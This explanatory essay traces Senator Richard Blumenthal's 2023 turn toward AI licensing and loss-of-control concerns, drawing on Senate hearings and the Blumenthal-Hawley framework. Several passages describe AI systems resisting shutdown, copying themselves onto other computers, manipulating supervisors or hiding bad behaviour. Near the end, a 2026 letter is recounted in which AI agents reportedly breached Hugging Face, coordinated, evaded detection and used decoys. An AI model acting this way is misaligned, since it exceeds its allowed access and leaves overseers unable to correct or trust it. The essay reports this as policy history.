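# Senator Richard Blumenthal's 2023 turn to AI licensing and catastrophic-risk oversight

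## Blumenthal's technology record and the May 2023 hearing

Richard Blumenthal is a Democratic US senator from Connecticut. In 2023 he chaired a series of Senate hearings on artificial intelligence, and in September of that year he and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed requiring companies that develop powerful AI models to get a federal licence. Before the hearings, Blumenthal's work on technology had mostly consisted of suing and questioning internet companies over harm to consumers, especially children, and had not included licensing. The head of an AI company raised the idea at Blumenthal's first AI hearing, on 16 May 2023.

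Blumenthal had spent most of his career in law enforcement. According to his Senate office's biography, he was the US attorney for Connecticut from 1977 to 1981, sat in both houses of the state legislature, and then served as the state's attorney general from 1991 to 2011. A state attorney general can sue companies on the public's behalf. Blumenthal helped lead the states' campaign against the tobacco companies, which brought Connecticut a multi-billion-dollar settlement. He also helped lead a coalition of all 50 states that won child-protection agreements from social networking sites. He entered the Senate in January 2011.

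In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The subcommittee covers online privacy, civil rights and the effects of new technologies, according to a press release that Public (2024) distributed. It can summon witnesses, question them under oath and draft bills, but a bill becomes law only if the Senate and the House pass it and, normally, the president signs it.

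### His agenda before ChatGPT

The oldest issue in Blumenthal's technology record was Section 230, a 1996 law under which an online platform does not count as the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed by a post can sue its author, but usually not the site. The law became an obstacle for Blumenthal in 2010, when he led 21 state attorneys general in demanding that Craigslist, a classified advertising site, shut its adult services section because of advertisements for prostitution and trafficking. *Attorney General Seeks Confirmation Of Craigslist Adult Services Closure* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2010) records that Craigslist closed the section about two weeks later. That month, Blumenthal told the Hartford Courant that the immunity websites claimed "should be substantially reduced" and that websites deserved the same legal status as newspapers that abet crime, according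 to Computerworld's *Craigslist to state attorneys* (2010). In May 2023 he said he had called for abolishing Section 230 some 15 years earlier, but his 2010 remarks were milder, and in 2021 he was still talking about narrowing the law.

Blumenthal made the 2021 remarks on 5 October, at the best-known of his hearings on social media. As chair of a different subcommittee, on consumer protection, he took testimony from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had disclosed internal company documents. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), he compared the documents to the tobacco industry files he had seen as attorney general, which proved that the companies knew their product caused cancer and had hidden the research. His staff had set up a fake Instagram account with an interest in extreme dieting, and Instagram had recommended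 posts to it that glorified eating disorders. He favoured reducing platforms' immunity where their algorithms amplify illegal conduct. He also said he would pursue making companies disclose their research and having independent reviewers examine their algorithms, and both ideas reappeared, little changed, in his AI proposals.

After five hearings, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act on 16 February 2022, as the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn announced in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2022). They reintroduced it in May 2023, the month of the AI hearing. The bill would require social media platforms to put children's well-being first and to undergo independent audits.

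His main competition bill was the Open App Markets Act of August 2021. It would stop app store operators, chiefly Apple and Google, from forcing app makers to use the stores' payment systems, as Axios reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill targets Google and Apple app stores* (2021). The Judiciary Committee passed it by a wide margin in February 2022. The bill did not become law, and its sponsors reintroduced it in June 2025.

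None of this concerned advanced AI, and the closest he came was self-driving cars. In April 2018, after two fatal crashes, he rode in a self-driving car and said it was frightening to see "no hands on the wheel". Claims Journal's *Senator Wants More Safeguards for Self-Driving Cars* (2018) reports that he called for a manual override, publication of safety data from the testing period, and rules that would cover cars already on the road. "I'm not a luddite," he added. In 2021 he and Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, pressed federal agencies to investigate a deadly crash in Texas and Tesla's marketing of its Autopilot system. He also belonged to the subcommittee that held a hearing on machine learning in December 2017. But it is hard to find statements he made before 2023 about more general or more powerful AI, and even harder to find any about AI as a threat to human survival.

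### The cloned voice and the three principles

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official record of the first AI hearing. It opens with audio that sounded like Blumenthal warning about disinformation, the exploitation of personal data, and algorithms that perpetuate discrimination. He then told the audience that neither the voice nor the words were his. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing, and separate voice-cloning software had produced the audio using his Senate floor speeches. Retellings sometimes credit ChatGPT with both the text and the voice.

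Blumenthal had also asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes. It cited his "strong record in advocating for consumer protection and civil rights", and his concern with data privacy and discrimination in automated decisions. A chatbot's explanation of its own output is poor evidence of how that output was produced, and Blumenthal spoke only of "apparent reasoning". Still, the reply summarized his public record up to then fairly accurately. He was troubled that the software could instead have used his voice to endorse Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin.

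His own opening statement stayed close to his earlier agenda. He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes as harms that were already visible. His "biggest nightmare" was job losses on the scale of a new industrial revolution. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice on AI.

Blumenthal offered three principles. The first was transparency: companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and the public should get scorecards or something like nutrition labels. The second was limits on use, including bans where the risk is extreme; his examples were commercial invasions of privacy and decisions that affect people's livelihoods. The third was accountability: AI companies and their clients should be liable for the harm they cause.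 He cited Section 230 as the mistake not to repeat. He did not propose licences or a new agency in his prepared opening.

### Where the licensing idea came from

A few minutes later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in his opening statement that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing AI models above a certain threshold of capability. A company would then need a permit to build or release such a model, and the government could refuse or withdraw that permit.

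Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, turned the suggestion into a plan. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes. Graham then proposed an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" that could issue licences and take them away, and Altman responded enthusiastically.

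John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, drew out the details. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman had three:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could revoke the licence.
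- Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment. One example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and get out onto other computers.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit compliance.

That left the question of which models would need a licence. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on it. The easiest cut-off, Altman said, would be the amount of computing that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a cut-off based on what a model can do, which is harder to write down but more accurate, and he offered two examples off the cuff: the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that he wanted licensing less for the models of 2023 than for what would come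 on the way to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human abilities. He did not want it to slow down start-ups, individual researchers or open-source developers. The burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others at the front. (Altman later reversed his position on licensing.)

The other two witnesses favored different approaches. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry's methods, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for new drugs. A developer would have to make a safety case showing that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would judge it before the product reached roughly 100 million people. He also wanted a cabinet-level agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. Marcus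 thus focused on mass deployment, while Altman's scheme also covered development.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for regulating specific uses of AI, such as in hiring or elections, rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Graham asked her whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." She conceded only that some tools might need a licence. Her position was partly based on the fact that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on present harms while Congress built something new.

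Two senators challenged this position. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono's objection was more basic. A general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, will write a joke or material for election fraud for the same user, so a rule that sorts AI by use is hard to apply to it. Hirono ran out of time before Montgomery could answer. Later, when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble, specialised agency alongside existing ones, Montgomery said, "Oh, absolutely." By the end of the morning, IBM's opposition was less firm than it had sounded under Graham's questioning.

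Marcus, who favoured an agency, warned that licensing could shut out small competitors and achieve little else if the rules were so burdensome that only big companies could meet them. He called this regulatory capture, which means that an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to regulate. Hawley had the same worry about agencies in general and said he would rather let injured people sue.

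### What Blumenthal made of it

Earlier, in the first round of questions, Blumenthal had reminded Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal said was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

It is strange to read a sentence about humanity's continued existence as a remark about jobs, but Altman also took the question as one about employment. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, was a tool and not a creature, that it did tasks rather than whole jobs, and that better jobs would follow. Montgomery talked about retraining workers. Marcus talked about jobs too, but then said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal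 invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction or superhuman machines, and Blumenthal thanked him and moved on.

Near the end of the hearing, Altman said it had rightly dealt mostly with current risks, but that more capable systems were perhaps not very far off and also needed discussion. Blumenthal, who had talked to him in private, agreed that the danger from more capable AI "certainly may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He did not say what the danger was, though he did not seem to be talking about jobs. This was the only point in the hearing where he gave his own view on risks from AI well beyond the systems of the day.

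Blumenthal's experience made him wary of creating a new agency. He told the witnesses that he had spent most of his career in enforcement, and that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and, above all, scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he included failures by the Food and Drug Administration, which Marcus had proposed as a model. He considered licensing and a new agency only words and concepts so far, and thought the hard part was writing enforceable rules that fit the risk. He was slightly more open to the idea in his closing remarks, when he said that Congress does not always keep pace with technology and that this "may be a reason why we need a new agency".

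He was firmer about not wanting a pause. A March 2023 open letter, which Marcus had signed, called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Blumenthal said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign" because foreign adversaries would not stop.

### How the press received the hearing

Much of the coverage was about the hearing's cordial tone. Axios (2023) called it Altman's "honeymoon phase" on Capitol Hill and contrasted it with the grilling that technology executives usually get from both parties. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson noted that Altman had agreed with everything the senators said and gone further. Her headline was more doubtful: *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief's pledge to work on guardrails?* (2023). The newsletter Last Week in AI reported in *Decoding the Discussion* that some observers had found the exchange "almost too friendly".

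The critics had reason to worry about industry influence. Altman had dined with members of the House before he testified, according to WKAR's *Congress is holding hearings on how to regulate emerging AI technology* (2023), and both Blumenthal and Booker mentioned private conversations with him. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations. In WNYC Studios' radio programme *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the host Brooke Gladstone compared this to asking the fox to guard the henhouse, and the journalist Will Oremus wondered whether it still counts as regulatory capture when senators willingly hand over control. Blumenthal told the hearing that industries always claim to favour rules, but never the rules on offer. Yet he judged the witnesses' willingness "genuine and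 authentic", whereas in October 2021 he had called Facebook morally bankrupt.

Most of the nearly three-hour hearing was about elections, copyright, local news, privacy, children and jobs. Late in the morning, Marcus observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". This contradicts Oremus's other complaint, that the hearing had dwelt on speculative, far-off dangers of AI going rogue. Blumenthal and Hawley took up long-term risk at their next hearing on AI regulation, in July.

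## Extinction and loss of control in Blumenthal's statements

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after the first hearing, Blumenthal named human extinction as a possible danger of AI and said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. He tended to list several dangers together, so it is hard to tell how seriously he took any one of them. Four of these dangers are worth separating because they have different causes and call for different policies.

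### Four worries

In September 2023, Blumenthal said "my nightmare is the massive unemployment that could be created", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Mass unemployment could happen if AI worked as its makers intended and employers stopped paying people to do the same work, even without a malfunction or criminal misuse.

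Deliberate misuse means that a person uses a working system to cause harm, such as by making a pathogen. In July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal spoke of "pandemic-grade viruses, or other kinds of evils purposely engineered by people". In the same sentence, he also mentioned a machine "out of control" and honest mistakes, covering at least three kinds of danger.

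Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Blumenthal gave the examples of a device "programmed to resist any turning off" and an AI that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened.

Either misuse or loss of control of AI could in theory lead to extinction, though most cases of either would fall far short of it. Blumenthal came closest to asserting a risk of extinction in his own voice when he said, "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs". He assumed that extinction was a danger and moved quickly to job loss, which he called potentially one of the worst nightmares "that we have".

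### The extinction statement of 30 May

Extinction became a much more respectable subject between the two hearings. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Altman and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* treated the statement as possible hype.

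The statement had no visible effect on Blumenthal at first. On 6 June he and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to researchers and that had leaked to the public within days. In the letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they raised concerns about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. They argued that a company can update a model it runs itself but can never take back one that anybody can download.

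Blumenthal did not cite the statement by name in July either, though he had very probably read it. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, quoted it in full and noted that all three of that day's witnesses had signed it. Blumenthal said he had read the witnesses' testimony, and he repeated an anecdote from Russell's. His remark that "many more than just the three of you" had mentioned an existential threat appears to refer to the signatories.

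### What the July witnesses said

The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three thought advanced AI could threaten humanity, but they differed in emphasis and gave different dates.

Amodei divided the risks by time. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, misuse of AI's growing scientific skill would come next, and systems autonomous enough to threaten humanity would come later. His opening statement focused on misuse. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could supply some of the specialised knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, AI would fill in all the missing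 pieces in two to three years, letting many more people carry out large-scale attacks. He was less specific about "truly autonomous" models, which he expected to take longer, but perhaps not much longer.

He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips and models, require safety tests before release, and pay for research on testing itself. The research was needed because, he admitted, nobody could yet reliably detect everything a model could do. Without better measurement, he said, any regulator's approval would be a rubber stamp. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened fast.

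Bengio talked more about loss of control. He had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or a few decades. The shorter estimate worried him because safety research would need more time. He wanted licences for the people and organisations that build powerful systems, far more money for safety research, and work on defences against "rogue" AI, since some people would break any rule. He said good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100. He based this figure on "my calculations" but did not show them at the hearing, so it is best treated as a strong opinion.

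Russell had spent a decade studying how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He thought language models were one part of artificial general intelligence, but that several breakthroughs were missing and nobody could say when they would come. The anecdote Blumenthal borrowed illustrates how hard breakthroughs are to predict. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

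Russell also conceded that nobody knew how to write a safety test that would rule out exactly those systems that threaten human survival. He therefore proposed banning behaviour that people can recognise. If a system copied itself, broke into other computers or helped terrorists build biological weapons, it would have to come off the market until its maker could show that it would not do so again. The threat of losing a product would push companies to understand their own systems. He also supported licensing and a national agency.

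### Blumenthal's July opening

Blumenthal began by saying that the word he had heard from constituents "again and again and again" since the first hearing was "scary". When he told people about cures for disease, their attention stayed on "the science fiction image" of a machine out of control. He then told the witnesses that their testimony reinforced these nightmares, and described their views on the dangers, "potentially even human extinction", as objective and based on fact.

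After describing other people's fears with approval, Blumenthal gave his own view, saying "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". He had been wary of creating one in May. Now he wanted an agency that would both write rules and invest in research on countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". He said the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier were a good start but unspecific and unenforceable.

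The research role probably came partly from Bengio, who had asked for almost the same thing. But Blumenthal put the work inside an American regulator, whereas Bengio wanted several secure, non-profit laboratories in allied countries, partly in case one of the countries stopped being a democracy. Russell agreed that such a body should fund and coordinate research, but warned that no government agency could match what companies were spending.

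Blumenthal was less careful about dates. He told the witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away" from superhuman AI, and said it was perhaps only a couple of years away. The witnesses had not agreed on that. Bengio's range extended to a couple of decades, and Russell had declined to guess. Amodei had given a forecast of two to three years, but it was for people misusing AI in biology, and Blumenthal applied it to superhuman AI.

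Blumenthal went on to describe superhuman AI as a system that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply. Bioterrorism, election interference and attacks on public utilities are familiar worries for a senator, but in his examples the AI acts without a human culprit. All three are terrible examples of loss of control, though none involves extinction.

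In later questions, Blumenthal pressed the point, asking whether the law should require "safety brakes" (a way to shut a system down) and whether companies should have to report dangerous incidents, as airlines do. The witnesses supported both ideas. Even then, he said that a model spreading like a virus "seems a bit like science fiction". He also said he had been reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb, and found the comparison with AI inescapable. But he did not call for a pause in development, and predicted that there would not be one.

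His first question of the afternoon, however, was about the 2024 election. His staff also gave extinction less prominence than he had. The summary at the top of his office's release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, mentions disease, nuclear weapons and lost jobs, but extinction appears only in the transcript below. A second release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, puts its section on "autonomous & rogue AI" after the one on elections.

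Groups worried about extinction welcomed the hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the senators and witnesses for a "substantive discussion of existential risks". Its selection of quotations replaced Blumenthal's phrase about a "science fiction image" with an ellipsis, which made the passage sound more like his own forecast.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the March letter calling for a pause, applauded the choice of witnesses. In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, Aguirre (2023) wanted the government to have the legal and technical means to halt work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, and wanted developers to prove that a powerful system was safe before they could get a licence to deploy it. Blumenthal's licensing plans overlapped somewhat with these demands, but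 he had just dismissed a pause as unrealistic.

### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

Blumenthal returned to advanced AI at a hearing on 17 September 2024, with four witnesses who had worked in or around the big AI companies (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said insiders and the public differed most in their views of artificial general intelligence. The public often took it for science fiction or marketing, she said, while many people inside the companies thought they might build it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought one to three. Many insiders also believed that at worst it could cause "literal human extinction". Toner said she did not know how long there was to prepare, and asked for measures that would help however long that was, including transparency rules, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

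William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, thought such a system was plausible in as little as three years. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about that time. He worried about systems that carry out cyberattacks by themselves and systems that help people make biological weapons. He said nobody knew how to keep a system under control once it could manipulate its supervisors or hide bad behaviour until after its release.

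Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said she did not know what it would mean for a machine to have human-level intelligence, and thought the pursuit of general intelligence might be "inherently problematic". She argued that developers should build models for particular tasks, which would make them easier to test and control. Much of her testimony was about training data, which she said companies seldom examine properly.

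David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta, told Blumenthal that the date of human-level AI "might not be that important for you". Harris worked on bias, deepfakes and harm to children. At Russell's conferences he had met hundreds of computer scientists trying to prevent AI from causing human extinction, and he had not been sure what to think of them. But he found almost no disagreement on policy between them and people working on problems like his. Both groups wanted liability, licensing, registration and ways of tracing AI-generated content to its source.

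Blumenthal had opened the hearing by saying that human-level AI offered "even more frightening prospects for harm". He mentioned the estimate that it was 10 or 20 years away but stressed the estimate of one to three years. He said such a system could deceive and manipulate people and have "a mind of its own" in warfare. By the end he had come to agree with Harris about the forecasts, saying "It isn't that important and it shouldn't be that important" because the abuses were already happening. He added that he would not believe anyone who told him to relax for five or ten years, since a mistake would be so disastrous. He did not address Mitchell's doubts about the goal of human-level AI.

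Blumenthal never used the word "extinction" that day. When Saunders warned that an AI disaster could do to the industry what Chernobyl did to nuclear power, Blumenthal compared it to a food company's listeria outbreak, with product recalls and "a major marketing disaster". He was making a case for regulation that businesses might accept, but the harm he described was far less severe than human extinction.

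### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A common objection to warnings about extinction and loss of control is that they draw attention away from people AI is hurting now. Oremus made this complaint after the May hearing. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, TheWrap argued that whether AI "will kill us all" was less relevant than why oversight was taking so long.

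Harris's answer is the best one in the hearings, and it is stronger because Harris had worked on present harms. Amodei had offered a more technical version in 2023, in which compulsory tests could start with misinformation and later cover biological weapons and self-copying. The same inspectors would use the same legal powers for all of them.

Measures against catastrophic risk overlap only partly with measures against AI's present harms. Research on stopping a rogue AI doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring program. A licence aimed at the most powerful models could easily miss the small, free image generators that teenagers were using to make fake nude pictures of classmates, a problem Blumenthal raised in 2024. Congress also has limited time, and someone has to decide which tests to write first.

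There is little sign that Blumenthal's concern about loss of control crowded out his attention to other harms. He kept asking about elections, fraud and children at the same hearings where he discussed loss of control, and the Senate passed his Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024. He proposed less policy on unemployment than on the other dangers. In September 2023 he called it his nightmare and, almost immediately afterward, "an issue we don't deal with directly here".

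### Persuaded, relaying, or adding an argument?

The experts may have persuaded him to change his view. In May he had suggested that Altman's old warning about humanity's survival might refer to jobs. In July he took the danger at face value, had talked privately with Amodei about testing, and had changed his mind about an agency. His remark about unemployment in September 2023 counts somewhat against this explanation, though he was retelling his exchange with Altman ("I said my nightmare is...") and may only have been reporting what he had thought in May. Still, he could have named a worse fear then, seven weeks after the July hearing, and his opening statement did not mention extinction.

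Alternatively, he may have been passing on what witnesses and frightened constituents had told him. This fits his remarks on extinction very well, since he nearly always attributed the idea to somebody else. It does not fit his call for an agency, which he presented as his own conclusion, or the scenarios he said superhuman AI "evokes, for me".

Blumenthal may instead have found a new argument for measures he already wanted. Outside testing, disclosure and legal liability were on his list in May, before he said anything about extinction. His ready agreement with Harris in 2024 also suggests this, because a politician doesn't need to settle which danger is real if the remedies are the same. But licensing, a new agency and research on countermeasures were not on the May list, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

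Blumenthal seems to have mostly repeated other people's warnings about extinction, but to have been persuaded himself about loss of control. The best evidence is his letter to Altman of 9 September 2026, which expressed "serious alarm" about OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own (Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Blumenthal wrote that the agents had set up a message board to coordinate, tried to avoid detection, and planned to "sacrifice" some of their number as decoys. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), called the breach a loss-of-control scenario. He could now cite an actual incident instead of a forecast or a film plot. He asked for compulsory independent auditing and did not mention extinction.

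## The 2023 licensing framework and the arguments over it

Blumenthal told the July witnesses that the country needed a regulatory agency. About six weeks later, on 8 September 2023, he and Hawley announced a plan for one, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. It is a roughly 500-word outline for legislation. Blumenthal called it a "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

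### Who would need a licence

The official text on the U.S. Senate's website would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The rule for general-purpose models resembles Altman's proposal from May, while the rule for high-risk situations is closer to the use-based regulation that IBM preferred.

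To get a licence, a company would have to give the body information about its models and run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would work with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general with powers of their own. It would also report on technical progress and AI's economic effects. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture.

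To get a licence under the framework, a company would need a testing programme, but the framework sets no standard that its model must meet. Altman had asked in May for tests that a model must pass and for a power to revoke licences. The framework includes neither, though a later bill could have added both. It also has no compute threshold or other definition of "sophisticated", no rule for models that anyone can download, and no budget. The last two omissions are surprising because the senators had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak only three months earlier, and Blumenthal had warned in May that agencies without money and expertise fail.

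It is also unclear when a company would need its licence. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) interpreted the plan as limiting all work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. When Ossoff raised the question at a hearing on 12 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. Boeing can build a new plane, he said, but the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify it before an airline can fly it. He added that companies might have to tell the regulator when a training run starts and ends. The timing matters for catastrophic risk because a licence required only for release would not cover a model that is stolen, or escapes its developer's control, during development.

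### The other four parts

Much of the rest was Blumenthal's older agenda applied to AI. Developers would have to disclose their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers access to data, much as he had wanted Facebook to do in 2021. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to have a human review decisions that go against them. The framework would also require watermarks or similar labels on deepfakes, create a public database of models and incidents, and strictly limit generative AI for children.

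The framework does not mention extinction or loss of control. It also omits the research on countermeasures that Blumenthal had called for in July. It uses the phrase "safety brakes", which he had used in July to mean a way to shut a system down, but its examples are notices to consumers and human review. At the September hearing, Smith asked for something closer to the July meaning, a kind of circuit breaker for AI that runs an electrical grid or a water supply. Blumenthal also told that hearing that the framework "very much focuses on treatment of workers", but it mentions employment only as a subject for the oversight body's reports.

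The framework's national security section was less familiar to Blumenthal. It calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, objected at the hearing that no country controls a chokepoint in AI, and that customers who cannot buy American chips will buy others and write their software for those. NVIDIA had an obvious interest in this argument, though that does not make it wrong. Smith replied that a company should sometimes turn down a sale even if a competitor will make it.

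The liability part would let the oversight body and injured people sue AI companies for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. It would also make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. The senators had already introduced a bill to do this on 14 June. The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would have removed the immunity when the conduct behind a lawsuit or criminal charge involved a platform's use or provision of generative AI, but kept the protection for platforms that take down objectionable material in good faith. In the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), Blumenthal called the bill a first step in writing the rules of AI.

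The bill might not have changed much for chatbots. A chatbot writes its own text instead of hosting other people's posts, and Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers already questioned whether Section 230 applied. The bill would have settled that doubt in plaintiffs' favour but given them no new grounds to sue, so the framework's private right of action went further.

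### Can a model do grave harm on release?

The case for licensing depends on four claims: that some models can do serious harm once released, that lawsuits and existing agencies act too late to prevent it, that a regulator can tell safe models from unsafe ones, and that the benefit outweighs the loss of competition. The 12 September hearing tested all four claims. Smith and Dally testified alongside Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

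Dally said that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "is science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He argued that an AI model is a program that turns an input into an output, and that it cannot hurt anyone unless somebody connects the output to something harmful. In critical applications, he would keep a human between the two. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need licences, but he thought the risk depended on the application, so a model that chooses a medical procedure is more dangerous than one that controls a building's temperature.

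Blumenthal answered that science fiction "has a way of coming true", and that people were afraid whether or not the fear was based on fact. This was a weak reply, since public fear is not evidence of danger. Smith later gave a much better one while discussing something else with Ossoff. He imagined an academic's small open model that does only four things well, but that somebody could use to create the next pandemic virus. Dally's safeguard of keeping a human in the loop doesn't help if that human is the attacker. It also relies on every company choosing to use it, and by 2026 companies were selling agents that act for long periods without anyone approving each step. Dally's confidence looks misplaced after the Hugging Face breach.

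### Lawsuits, captured agencies and existing law

In May, Hawley had proposed lawsuits as an alternative to licensing. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the pattern for a century. He asked why Congress should not "just let people sue you", which it could do by creating a federal private right of action, open to class actions, for anyone harmed by generative AI. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and is poorly suited to some harms, such as billions of pieces of misinformation from a foreign government. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Hawley answered that the threat of being sued works before any case reaches court, and asked how IBM would like to face a suit for $100 billion.

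Hawley has a good argument about ordinary harms. A company that expects to pay for a defective product has a reason to test it first, and a judge is harder for an industry to capture than a specialised agency. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risk. No AI company could pay the damages from a pandemic, so once a potential judgment is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one adds no deterrence, and a court cannot undo the deaths.

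The framework combined the two remedies. A licence would apply before anyone was hurt, and injured people could still sue if the agency turned out to be weak or captured. Hawley could therefore support it while remaining suspicious of agencies. He had little trust in companies either, and at the September hearing he pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13. Smith said he was not asking for trust, and "that's why you have a licensing obligation", but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

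Other critics thought existing law was enough. Blumenthal replied that the country has laws on airline and drug safety, yet nobody concludes that it can do without specific rules for cars or medical devices. This shows that general protections leave gaps. But his examples are rules for particular products, so they support new rules for AI in medicine or transport at least as well as they support a licence for general-purpose models. The better argument for a central body is that a model like GPT-4 does not fall within any one agency's field. Smith wanted a licensing body for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses. He also wanted every other agency to have enough expertise to assess AI in its own field, with the Food and Drug Administration, for example, still approving drugs.

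### Can a regulator tell which models are safe?

In July, Amodei and Russell had both admitted that nobody had a reliable test for the most dangerous abilities. In its commentary on the framework, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the related point that the government has to define safety, responsibility and harm before it can license AI companies. CSET did not oppose licensing, which its executive director had raised as a possibility before a House committee in June, and it offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a place to start.

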